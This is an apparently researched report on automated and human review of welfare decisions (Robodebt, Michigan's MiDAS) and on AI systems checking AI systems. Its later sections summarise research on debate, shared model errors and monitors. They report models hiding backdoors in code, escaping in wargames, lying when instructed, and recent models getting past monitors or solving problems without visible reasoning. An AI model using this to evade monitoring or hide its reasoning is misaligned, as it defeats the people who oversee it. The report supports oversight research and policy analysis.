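A reviewer can share a mistaken reading of the law with the system it checks. A second program written from DHS's instructions would have repeated DHS's legal error, and could have caught only programming mistakes in the first program, such as wages counted twice.

Even if two programs both interpret the law correctly, they can make the same error because they use the same data. If an employer has reported the wrong dates for a job, for example, both programs will use those dates, and comparing their results will not reveal the mistake. To find it, somebody has to check the payslips or the employer's payroll records.

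Reviewers that use AI can also rely on the same model, sometimes without the agency realising. Deloitte's in-house assistant and the tools that helped its staff analyse the TCF code had different names and purposes, but both used GPT-4o. Buying a reviewer from another supplier may not help if it is built on the same model. Even separately developed models can have similar weaknesses. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

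An agency can also introduce the flaw by testing a reviewer on how often it agrees with the agency's past decisions, which gives higher scores to reviewers that miss more errors. In the illustrative example, a perfect reviewer would disagree with 50,000 of the million decisions and score 95 per cent. A reviewer that applied the mistaken rule but caught every other error would score 98 per cent, and a program that approved everything would score 100 per cent. To avoid rewarding missed errors, the agency needs test cases in which someone has established the right answer from other evidence.

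### When approved decisions become the standard

The problem can get worse over time if an agency treats approved decisions as correct answers. Suppose a program applies a mistaken rule and a reviewer that shares the rule approves the results. The agency later trains a new model on these decisions, and the model learns the mistake. The agency then tests the model on other approved decisions that contain the same mistake, so the model scores well. Because of the good score, managers send fewer cases to human staff. Staff then record fewer corrections, so the next model's training data contains even less evidence of the error.

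Appeals are unlikely to break this feedback loop if they are as rare as they were under Robodebt. Robodebt's software followed fixed rules and did not learn from past cases. But if DHS had trained a model on its debt records and counted every unchallenged debt as correct, the tribunal's rulings would have corrected very few of those records. DHS made a similar mistake when it took the pilot's high rate of debts as a sign of success.

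A model does not always copy the mistakes in its training data. When Goel and colleagues trained a larger model on answers from a smaller, weaker one, the larger model improved most on tasks where the two had differed most, apparently because it could combine the weaker model's answers with what it had already learned. A model might therefore avoid repeating scattered errors in an agency's records. A mistaken rule is probably harder to avoid, because it appears consistently in the records and the model may have no other information about what a person earned.

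### Programs that failed together

Software engineers met this problem long before governments used AI. In N-version programming, several teams work separately to write a program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. With only two versions, a disagreement can serve as an alarm. For example, Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. This arrangement protects passengers from an error in one program, but if both programs make the same error, the signals may stay green.

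Advocates of multi-version programming assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported the first large experiment designed to test this, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs per input with those of a reference program they trusted.

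The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst was correct on 99 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

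About half the faults affected more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers when a computer rounds the numbers. Other students had to test whether three points lay on a straight line and forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately get the same parts wrong. They did not think the specification had caused these faults.

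Differences in how hard errors are to detect can make reviewers' misses correlated even if the reviewers have nothing else in common. Suppose two reviewers each miss 1 per cent of easy errors and 19 per cent of hard ones, and there are as many easy errors as hard ones. Each reviewer misses 10 per cent overall. But both miss the same error in 1.81 per cent of cases, nearly twice the 1 per cent predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates, because most of their misses are hard errors.

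Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment, arguing that the student programmers had worked too casually, that the problem was too small and the testing inadequate, and that their own experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles had given different results. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the programs in their experiment had failed on only 0.07 per cent of inputs on average. In one of the critics' own experiments the figure was 27 per cent, though its test cases may have been unusually difficult.

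They also argued that the critics had measured the wrong thing, because the Los Angeles researchers had counted identical faults in the code, and programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. Nobody had tested whether the Los Angeles programs failed independently. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, tested 20 programs developed by a similar method and found that they did not fail independently.

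The critics were right that a small problem and student programmers limit what one experiment can show, and Knight and Leveson had restricted their conclusion to the problem they studied. But the critics had no data showing that a stricter method would make failures independent. Such data may be impossible to get for software that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at that level of reliability.

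The extra programs in the 1986 experiment were useful even though their failures were correlated. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while a group of three that voted failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on about one. Similarly, a second automated reviewer may be worth its small cost for the extra errors it finds, provided the agency does not treat its approval as strong evidence that no others remain.

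AI has revived interest in the method because it makes extra versions cheap to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which write and test programs with little human help. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but the worst groups still failed 419 times. The most common mistake, which appeared in programs from several agents, was to calculate the circle passing through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them.

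A larger study suggests that using several AI models helps only partly. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 language models write programs for 224 problems. Majority voting achieved about 44 per cent of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30 per cent when a single model had written all the versions. Changing the wording of the instructions made almost no difference.

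These experiments probably understate the danger for a government agency. The researchers counted a program as correct if it did what the specification required. In an agency, the specification is usually somebody's interpretation of the law. If that interpretation is wrong, every program that follows it will be wrong in the same cases, and voting among them will not correct the errors.

### The identical-earnings test

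Robodebt also included a check that could have worked. According to Manthorpe, when Services Australia began searching for averaged debts in November 2019, it sorted its debts by how much of the debt period showed identical earnings in consecutive fortnights. The agency considered averaging highly likely if the proportion was 90 per cent or more, possible if it was between 1 and 89 per cent, and unlikely if it was zero. Staff examined the highly likely group first.

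The test works because long runs of identical earnings are rare. In his analysis for the royal commission, Peter Whiteford found almost nobody with completely stable earnings (ANU Reporter, *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*).

From the start, a simple program could have checked the fortnightly earnings behind each debt before DHS sent the notice, and flagged any debt with a long run of identical amounts for an officer. It could also have reported the proportion of debts flagged each week. Because most of the debts relied on averaging, that proportion would have been far too high to reflect how people are really paid.

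This program would have used some of the same records as the software that raised the debts, but it would have checked whether the earnings looked real instead of repeating the calculation or relying on the department's reading of the law. The more completely the original software had averaged a person's income, the easier it would have been for the program to flag the debt, whereas a recalculation would have missed the error.

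The earnings test would still have made mistakes, flagging some people on steady wages, for whom the average was correct, and missing some debts in which averaging filled only an isolated fortnight. Staff also needed other evidence, such as file notes and the dates the employer had reported. In February 2020 the agency widened its search to include debts from before the online system and others that its systems had not captured, and found more than 97,000 additional averaged debts. Because these debts were outside the original search, the figure does not measure how many the earnings test would have missed.

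A flag would also have shown only that DHS had averaged someone's income, which officials running the scheme already knew. But with regular figures on averaging, the Ombudsman or a Senate committee could at least have asked specific questions.

The agency had similar trouble with a related method called income apportionment. According to a Services Australia document released in 2024 through Right to Know, a freedom-of-information website, the agency still had no marker showing which debts relied on this method. Staff checking a sample waited 12 weeks for paper files from the archives, and in 20 cases they found no records.

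### Who checks the checker

If a reviewer can be wrong, someone should presumably check the reviewer, and then someone should check that person. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, discussed this problem in *The Audit Society*. *In checking, we trust*, a Times Higher Education review of the book, describes an example in which four people loading trucks hire a fifth to make sure none of them slacks off. The fifth could slack off too, and so could a sixth hired to watch the fifth. Power considered checking on this scale pathological, and thought it impossible to imagine a society that checked everything and trusted nothing.

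In an article for The Independent in the 1990s, Power wrote that the public sector and business needed strict external audits to prevent fraud and waste. But he complained that Britain had let a narrow kind of audit displace other forms of accountability, and he wanted more forms that were public, local and face to face. Power (2000), in *The audit society*, later acknowledged that many of the book's claims needed more empirical support, but he thought its arguments could also apply to other kinds of monitoring.

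The Robodebt refunds involved such a chain of checkers. Staff decided whether each debt was based on averaging. Quality officers rechecked some of their decisions, and Services Australia hired the consultancy KPMG to assess the whole process. The Ombudsman then examined all this work, including KPMG's report. Manthorpe notes that the agency estimated in June 2020 that between 2,000 and 6,000 averaged debts might still escape detection, though it was unclear how it reached that figure. KPMG recorded that the agency accepted a high remaining risk of missing some.

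The chain ended there because the agency decided to tolerate the remaining errors. The agency also gave people an online tool to ask whether their debt qualified for a refund. This involved people who might know something the checkers did not, though Manthorpe thought the agency should do more to tell them about the tool.

Agencies usually stop checking when more checks would cost too much or the remaining risk seems acceptable. Better evidence can also settle a particular question. A genuine payslip shows what a person earned in a fortnight, no matter how many programs calculated a different amount. A payslip cannot settle whether averaging was lawful, but the Federal Court did so in *Amato*. Courts make mistakes too, but the government has to obey their orders unless a higher court overturns them.

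## What experiments show about AI systems checking AI systems

Developers train language models partly on human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. This works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work is too abundant or too hard for people to check unaided. The term goes back to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) distinguish methods that train a model so that honest answers earn the most reward from methods that catch false or harmful output while the model is in use. Automated review in government resembles the second kind.

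### The main methods

An AI critic lists possible faults in an answer, and a person then uses the list to judge the answer. The Insight program at the US Social Security Administration does something similar with judges' decisions. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which people found about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries when they saw a model's critiques than they found unaided.

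In debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models defend opposing answers to a question over several rounds. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks an answer. The method depends on false claims being easier to expose than to defend.

A weaker model can also supervise a stronger one by labelling examples for it to learn from. Goel and colleagues tried this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The larger models started with an average accuracy of 75.1 per cent, and their smaller supervisors, which had already trained on the tasks, averaged 4.1 points more. After learning from the supervisors' imperfect answers, the larger models overtook the supervisors, reaching 82.5 per cent. Learning from verified answers instead would have brought them to 86.3 per cent.

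In a chain of overseers, people check a modestly capable model, that model supervises a somewhat stronger one, and the stronger one supervises the next.

It is hard to measure whether any of these methods works. Most experiments on debate record how often the judge reaches the right answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that a judge who believed everything a model said would do well on this measure, because current models are usually right, but would provide no oversight. They instead compare the judge's confidence in the true answer when a model argues for it with the judge's confidence in a false answer when a model argues for that. The score is zero if lying works as well as honesty. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 and the false one 0.6, the score is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29.

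In a small trial on 100 school mathematics problems, debate scored highest. Letting the judge question a single adviser, which might be defending the wrong answer, scored lower than having the judge decide alone. The trial used only one judge, the weak model GPT-4o-mini, and the models lied only because the researchers told them to.

Recchia and colleagues raise the different objection that a judge can reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason. They published five sets of problems in which experts had marked the real error, because few experiments check whether the judge found it. Robodebt's pilot had this weakness, because reviewing officers mostly corrected small miscalculations while the averaging continued.

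### Similar models and shared errors

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right. If two independent models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly, they will both be right on 81 per cent of them. To find out whether models make the same mistakes, Goel and colleagues had to subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), is

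(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A CAPA score of zero means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and a positive score means they agree more. An older measure, error consistency, counted two models as agreeing whenever both were wrong. CAPA counts only matching answers and accounts for the probability each model assigns to each option.

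Suppose two models each get 80 per cent of a set of ten-option questions right. If their answers were independent, they would choose the same right answer on 64 per cent of the questions and the same wrong answer on about 0.4 per cent, for a total agreement of about 64.4 per cent. If they actually agree on 75 per cent, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644), or about 0.3. CAPA differs from the correlation between two reviewers' misses, so an agency could not use it directly to calculate how many errors would remain after two reviews.

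Goel and colleagues then tested whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. They took 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering 14 fields, and had 39 models answer them with and without the answer options. Nine models acted as judges, deciding without an answer key whether the free-form answers were correct. The multiple-choice results showed each model's actual accuracy and how closely its answers matched the judge's.

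One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct, compared with 67 per cent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, by 51 per cent to 41. The bias also extended beyond a judge's own family of models. Across the nine judges, the average correlation between the marks a model received and its similarity to the judge was 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because accurate models resemble good judges. After Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and was still statistically significant for all nine judges.

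"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar errors. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. If the trend continues, a panel of several AI judges will add less and less to the opinion of a single judge.

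This evidence is correlational, and it comes from multiple-choice questions and from models now well behind the best. A more recent experiment is closer to a direct test, because the researchers knew where the flaw was. *Alignment and Control* (2026), a research digest, reports that Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues built activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about the internal activity of another model. They built them from two versions of the model OLMo-2, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation of the version it was built from but caught the other version's. Twenty more models, each with a secret word, showed the same pattern.

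The oracle's failure is a small example of recursive failure, because the checker inherited the flaw it was supposed to find. The experiment also supports using a reviewer with a different origin, although Goel and colleagues' results suggest that choosing a model from a different developer does not guarantee different errors.

### When the overseer is weaker

If the best models share many errors, an agency or developer might prefer to have an older, simpler model that it has had time to test do the reviewing. But that model may not understand the work it is checking. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much this matters by having models play games in which one side oversees the other.

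They rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the overseer has a rating of *G* and its opponent a rating of *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Players with equal ratings have an even chance of winning, and a player rated 400 points lower should win about 9 per cent of games. But general ability raises a model's skill more in some games than in others. Engels and colleagues took general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers, and estimated how fast skill in each role of each game rose with general ability. They then projected how often oversight would succeed against a model with a general rating 400 points higher than the overseer's.

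| Game | Stronger model's task | Overseer's task | Projected success of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Defend an assigned answer, true or false | Pick the true answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Pose as an innocent player | Identify the impostor and vote it out | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a fault in a working program | Flag the program as suspicious | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Prevent the escape | 9.4% |

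The 51.7 per cent for debate is weak evidence that it works across a gap of this size, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Debate looks by far the safest of the games, but in the others an overseer playing at random would almost never win. More encouragingly, better judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge.

The projections allow for a chain of overseers. Adding intermediate models narrows the gap at each step, but every step has to succeed. Four steps that each succeed 90 per cent of the time all succeed only about 66 per cent of the time. A second review of the same decision, by contrast, adds another chance to catch an error. Engels and colleagues found that a longer chain helps when overseers gain more from extra ability than their opponents do, and that a single step is best when the game strongly favours the opponent. They multiplied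 the steps' chances of success, but acknowledged that in practice errors at one step could make errors at the next more or less likely.

The low figures also need some caution because they come from lines fitted to the results, not from counting games at that gap. In the Backdoor Code games the models played, even the strongest attackers did not clearly win more than half the time against the weakest overseers. More capable models succeeded more often mainly because their altered programs worked, not because they hid the fault better. In all four games, the models played roles the researchers had given them.

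### What prover-estimator debate proves

Debate has a known weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater divides all the possible factors into ranges and asserts that each range contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these assertions is false but cannot say which one, and so cannot win by pointing to the error.

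*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; first version 2025) presents a form of debate designed to prevent obfuscation. One model, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other model, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each claim is true, not find the false one. The prover then picks a claim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in turn. After several rounds, the claim is simple enough for a person to judge. The prover earns a reward only if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error, and a larger error brings a larger reward.

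In the example of the large number, suppose the prover names ten ranges and neither model can identify which one contains a factor. The estimator gives each range a one in ten chance. The range the prover picks will probably not contain a factor, and the estimator will then be wrong by only 0.1. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error falls to at most 0.01, so the prover gains almost nothing from an argument that neither model can follow.

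The theorem has two halves. An honest prover with a suitable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) against any estimator. Here *d* is the depth of the argument, the number of times the prover breaks it down, and *ρ* measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the smaller claims. The other half concerns a dishonest prover. For any such prover there is an estimator, using not much more computation, that holds the prover's average reward to at most

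*P*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*,

where *P* is the proportion of questions the prover answers correctly and *η* is a small margin. Wrong answers therefore lower the reward. If training brings the two models to a stable point at which neither can gain by changing its strategy, the prover will answer almost every question correctly.

This result assumes that the prover can answer every smaller claim in its own argument and that the argument is stable. In a stable argument, if each smaller claim has a chance *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has a chance of at most *ρε* of being wrong. For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning the majority would require errors in a quarter of those positive studies, so *ρ* is 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right has a *ρ* of 100. An honest prover with only an unstable argument may lose, because the rules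 cannot distinguish it from a dishonest one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because they consider it safer than letting a dishonest prover win.

There are also practical drawbacks. With a *ρ* of 4 and a depth of three, the reward guaranteed to an honest prover is only 1/256, and the margin *η* must be even smaller to be useful. The estimator needs more computation as *η* shrinks, and about eight times as much with each extra claim per round. The theorem also assumes that the person who settles the last claim gets it right.

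The paper itself shows the value of a second reading. The definition of stability in an earlier version caused an error in the main theorem, which three of the authors found and fixed.

### AI monitors in use

Developers already use AI systems to monitor other AI systems without such guarantees. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes the usual arrangement in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). One AI agent carries out a long task, and a second reads its actions and written reasoning so that it can stop the first before it does harm. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models, and that the monitors are now the main oversight of developers' internal agents. Goel and colleagues' findings give a reason to worry about this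 choice, since a monitor from the same model family as the agent may share its errors.

In May 2026 AISI warned that oversight could become harder in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report that drew on 25 interviews with experts. AISI's follow-up in December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reported on tests of new models before release. It found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

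One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which gives a monitor something to read. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests by 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing any working, while the limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. In simulations, recent models were also more likely than earlier ones to get past monitors that looked only at their actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

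AISI has also shown how to estimate what an AI monitor misses. It used one to look for cheating in its own tests and compared the results with examples that staff had found by hand. It still treated the number of cases detected as a minimum.

### Tasks with and without an outside test

AI systems are most reliable as checkers, and easiest to check, when answers can be verified without relying on another model's judgment. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote it or whether that AI shares errors with other models. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. A machine-checked proof that Robodebt's software met its specification would have shown only that the software averaged people's income as specified.

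In other subjects, researchers can verify the answers in advance. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, cites a test of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which might take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 98 per cent of them, for less than US$3 each on average.

Models did much worse when they had to judge research ideas before anyone had tried them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident that one proposal was clearly better. Other researchers agreed with that choice an estimated 77 per cent of the time.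 The best model, Fable 5 from the AI company Anthropic, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and the worst about 41 per cent. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent.

The errors were partly systematic. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48 to 60 per cent but did not consistently improve the other models' scores.

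*TASTE* measures agreement with experts, not correctness. Before the discussions and the selection of confident judgements, researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal and that the models could not search the web. The paper's timetable supports the first point. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a larger collection of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, has the same limitation because its labels also come from human reviewers.

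The difficulty extends beyond research proposals. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November the research group Epoch AI gave real tasks from its work to six models, including the top two on its own index of AI capabilities, and that none met the standard it expects of employees.

### Which results apply to welfare decisions

The projections by Engels and colleagues, and AISI's findings about models that get past monitors, concern models that work against their overseers. Robodebt's software had no aims and applied a fixed rule, so these results do not indicate how many mistaken debts an AI reviewer would miss. They would matter more if an agency let AI agents handle cases with little supervision. A monitor that looks for disobedience would have found nothing wrong with Robodebt, because the software did what its designers intended. The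 people who withheld information from the Ombudsman did work against oversight, and an AI reviewer that relied on the department for its facts would have lacked that information too.

The evidence on shared errors is more relevant, at least if language models both make and review the decisions. AI judges tend to approve answers like their own, so an AI reviewer could pass a weak decision drafted by a similar model. But the evidence comes from academic exam questions, so it cannot show how large the effect would be in benefit cases. An agency would have to measure that on its own files.

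A language model might also have been a better check on Robodebt than a second copy of its rules. A capable model might have identified the same legal problem that government lawyers raised in 2014 if it had been given the text of the Social Security Act and asked whether income averaging complied with it. No experiment described here tested this. The result would also depend on the instructions, since an instruction to apply the department's guidelines would not have prompted a model to question them.

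Debate could have helped to bring that objection out. Only the applicant attended the tribunal's first tier, and the department did not have to defend averaging in public. A model assigned to attack each debt would at least have put the case against averaging on record. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate is less helpful here, because it depends on the person who judges the last claim. An officer can look at a payslip to check whether an employer paid someone $1,000 in a particular fortnight, but an officer who trusts the department's policy will wrongly accept that the Act permits averaging. Models trained on such answers would learn to defend averaging successfully.

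In many welfare decisions, a program can check dates, arithmetic and recorded earnings against documents, but it takes judgement to decide whether someone had a reasonable excuse for missing an appointment, or whether cancelling their payment is the right response. The scores on TASTE do not give an error rate for such questions, but an agency could cheaply borrow one of its methods. It could give a model the same file twice, with the evidence in a different order each time, and send the case to an officer if the recommendation changed.

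The legality of averaging was open to argument until a court ruled on it in *Amato*. A program could then have applied the ruling with a simple test that flagged every debt based only on averaged tax data, but DHS would first have had to record which debts those were.

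## What human reviewers catch and what they let through

Governments often respond to doubts about automated decisions by promising that a person will check them. Robodebt made this promise more attractive, because DHS had removed the compliance officers who used to find out what people had earned. But a reviewer needs time and evidence to find an error, and must be willing to disagree with the software.

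### Automation bias and selective acceptance

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. It can lead them to follow wrong advice, as when an officer approves an averaged debt despite contradictory payslips in the file. It can also lead them to fail to act because the machine gave no warning, as when an officer never opens a file the software did not flag. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the machine's output.

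The strength of automation bias depends on who is checking. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found the bias with four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks that matched their own work. Several of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the advice carefully.

People can also accept advice selectively. In two experiments, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. But in the second experiment they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A reviewer with the same tendency would let through more of the errors that harm these groups.

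*Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme*, a commentary in Monash Lens, suggests that automation bias helps explain why so many people trusted Robodebt. This bias can explain only part of the failure, because officers had instructions to average incomes and some senior officials concealed the legal objection.

### Experiments with caseworkers

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) measured how advice that is sometimes wrong affects caseworkers' answers. They recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for benefits, and gave each of them 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance. A control group of 31 answered alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance to control how many were wrong.

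| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 76.3% |

Even poor advice helped on average, but on the easiest questions, where the control group had done best, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. Caseworkers also rejected good advice, and they were usually wrong when they disagreed with the most accurate suggestions. Anyone who had copied those suggestions would have scored at least 96 per cent, about 20 points more than the caseworkers did. Even when every suggestion was correct, caseworkers answered only 65 per cent of the hard questions correctly, compared with 22 per cent for the control group.

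In the test, the caseworkers had little to check the suggestions against, because Gosciak and colleagues asked them not to look anything up and there was no case file that might have contradicted the chatbot. The caseworkers also advise applicants rather than decide claims.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a field trial in which public officials with more information did better. In an American county, teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, the teams could look at a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child entering foster care within two years. They looked at it in at least 73 per cent of those decisions.

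In the trial, which had a sample of 4,681, hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among children whose cases came with a score, although the teams investigated the same proportion of cases in both groups. The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that they had more time to consider the new allegation and recent changes in the family because the score summarised the family's history.

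Grimon and Mills estimated that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They could not test this directly, because letting the algorithm decide cases by itself was legally and practically impossible. The result also comes from a system in which staff made the decisions with advice from software, which differs from asking an officer to approve a finished debt calculation.

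Other officials have responded to predictions in ways their agencies did not plan. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, gave caseworkers at public employment agencies predictions of how long job seekers would be out of work. The aim was for caseworkers to put more effort into people at risk of long-term unemployment, but they changed their behaviour in other ways. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, caseworkers were unlikely to change a decision to match a score, and justified the difference by saying that the algorithm relied too heavily on historical data and lacked context. An agency therefore has to measure how its own staff respond to a particular tool.

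### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made some fraud findings entirely by computer and others with staff involvement, and later reviewed both. Its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), began operating in October 2013. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. MiDAS compared benefit claims with the wages employers reported each quarter. If an employer had not broken the wages down by week, the software divided them equally among the quarter's 13 weeks, so anyone who had claimed benefits in any of those weeks appeared to have been working. Robodebt also averaged income, but over a longer period.

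MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire. If the person didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it classified the case as intentional fraud. It did the same if the person denied intending to deceive but ticked "I needed the money" as the reason for claiming. The penalty could be four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo, who later sued, received a demand for US$7,095 in benefits and US$28,380 in penalties.

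The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed those that people had not appealed. It published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
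| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the agency reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70 per cent. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a higher figure, 93 per cent, from an early review of only some of the cases.

The difference between 85 and 44 per cent does not measure how much the investigators helped. The cases that reached them may already have been stronger. The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested on an unanswered questionnaire, which probably affected the fully automated cases most. A reversal also did not always mean that the person owed nothing. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud.

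Investigators let many errors through. By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). In 72 per cent of those reversals, or about a third of all the staff-involved cases reviewed by then, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter. Staff could use the same decision trees as the software, so many of them repeated its mistake.

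Cahoo's case shows how little difference human involvement could make. An examiner reviewed her file and opened the fraud case in May 2014. Because she had not answered the questionnaire, the agency found a year later that she had committed fraud. One of the contractors behind the system had recommended automation partly to end a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud". That reluctance might have protected some of the people whose fraud determinations the agency later reversed.

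The number of fully automated findings is uncertain. During litigation, the agency estimated that only 14.8 per cent of its findings might have been fully automated, but its 2017 review put 64 per cent of cases in that category. The two figures probably use different definitions of human involvement.

*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a state court approved a US$20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024. But in the federal case brought by Cahoo and others, an appeals court ruled in favour of two agency supervisors (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, FindLaw). The court noted that the plaintiffs had been able to appeal before the state took any money, and found that the supervisors had not broken any clearly established law.

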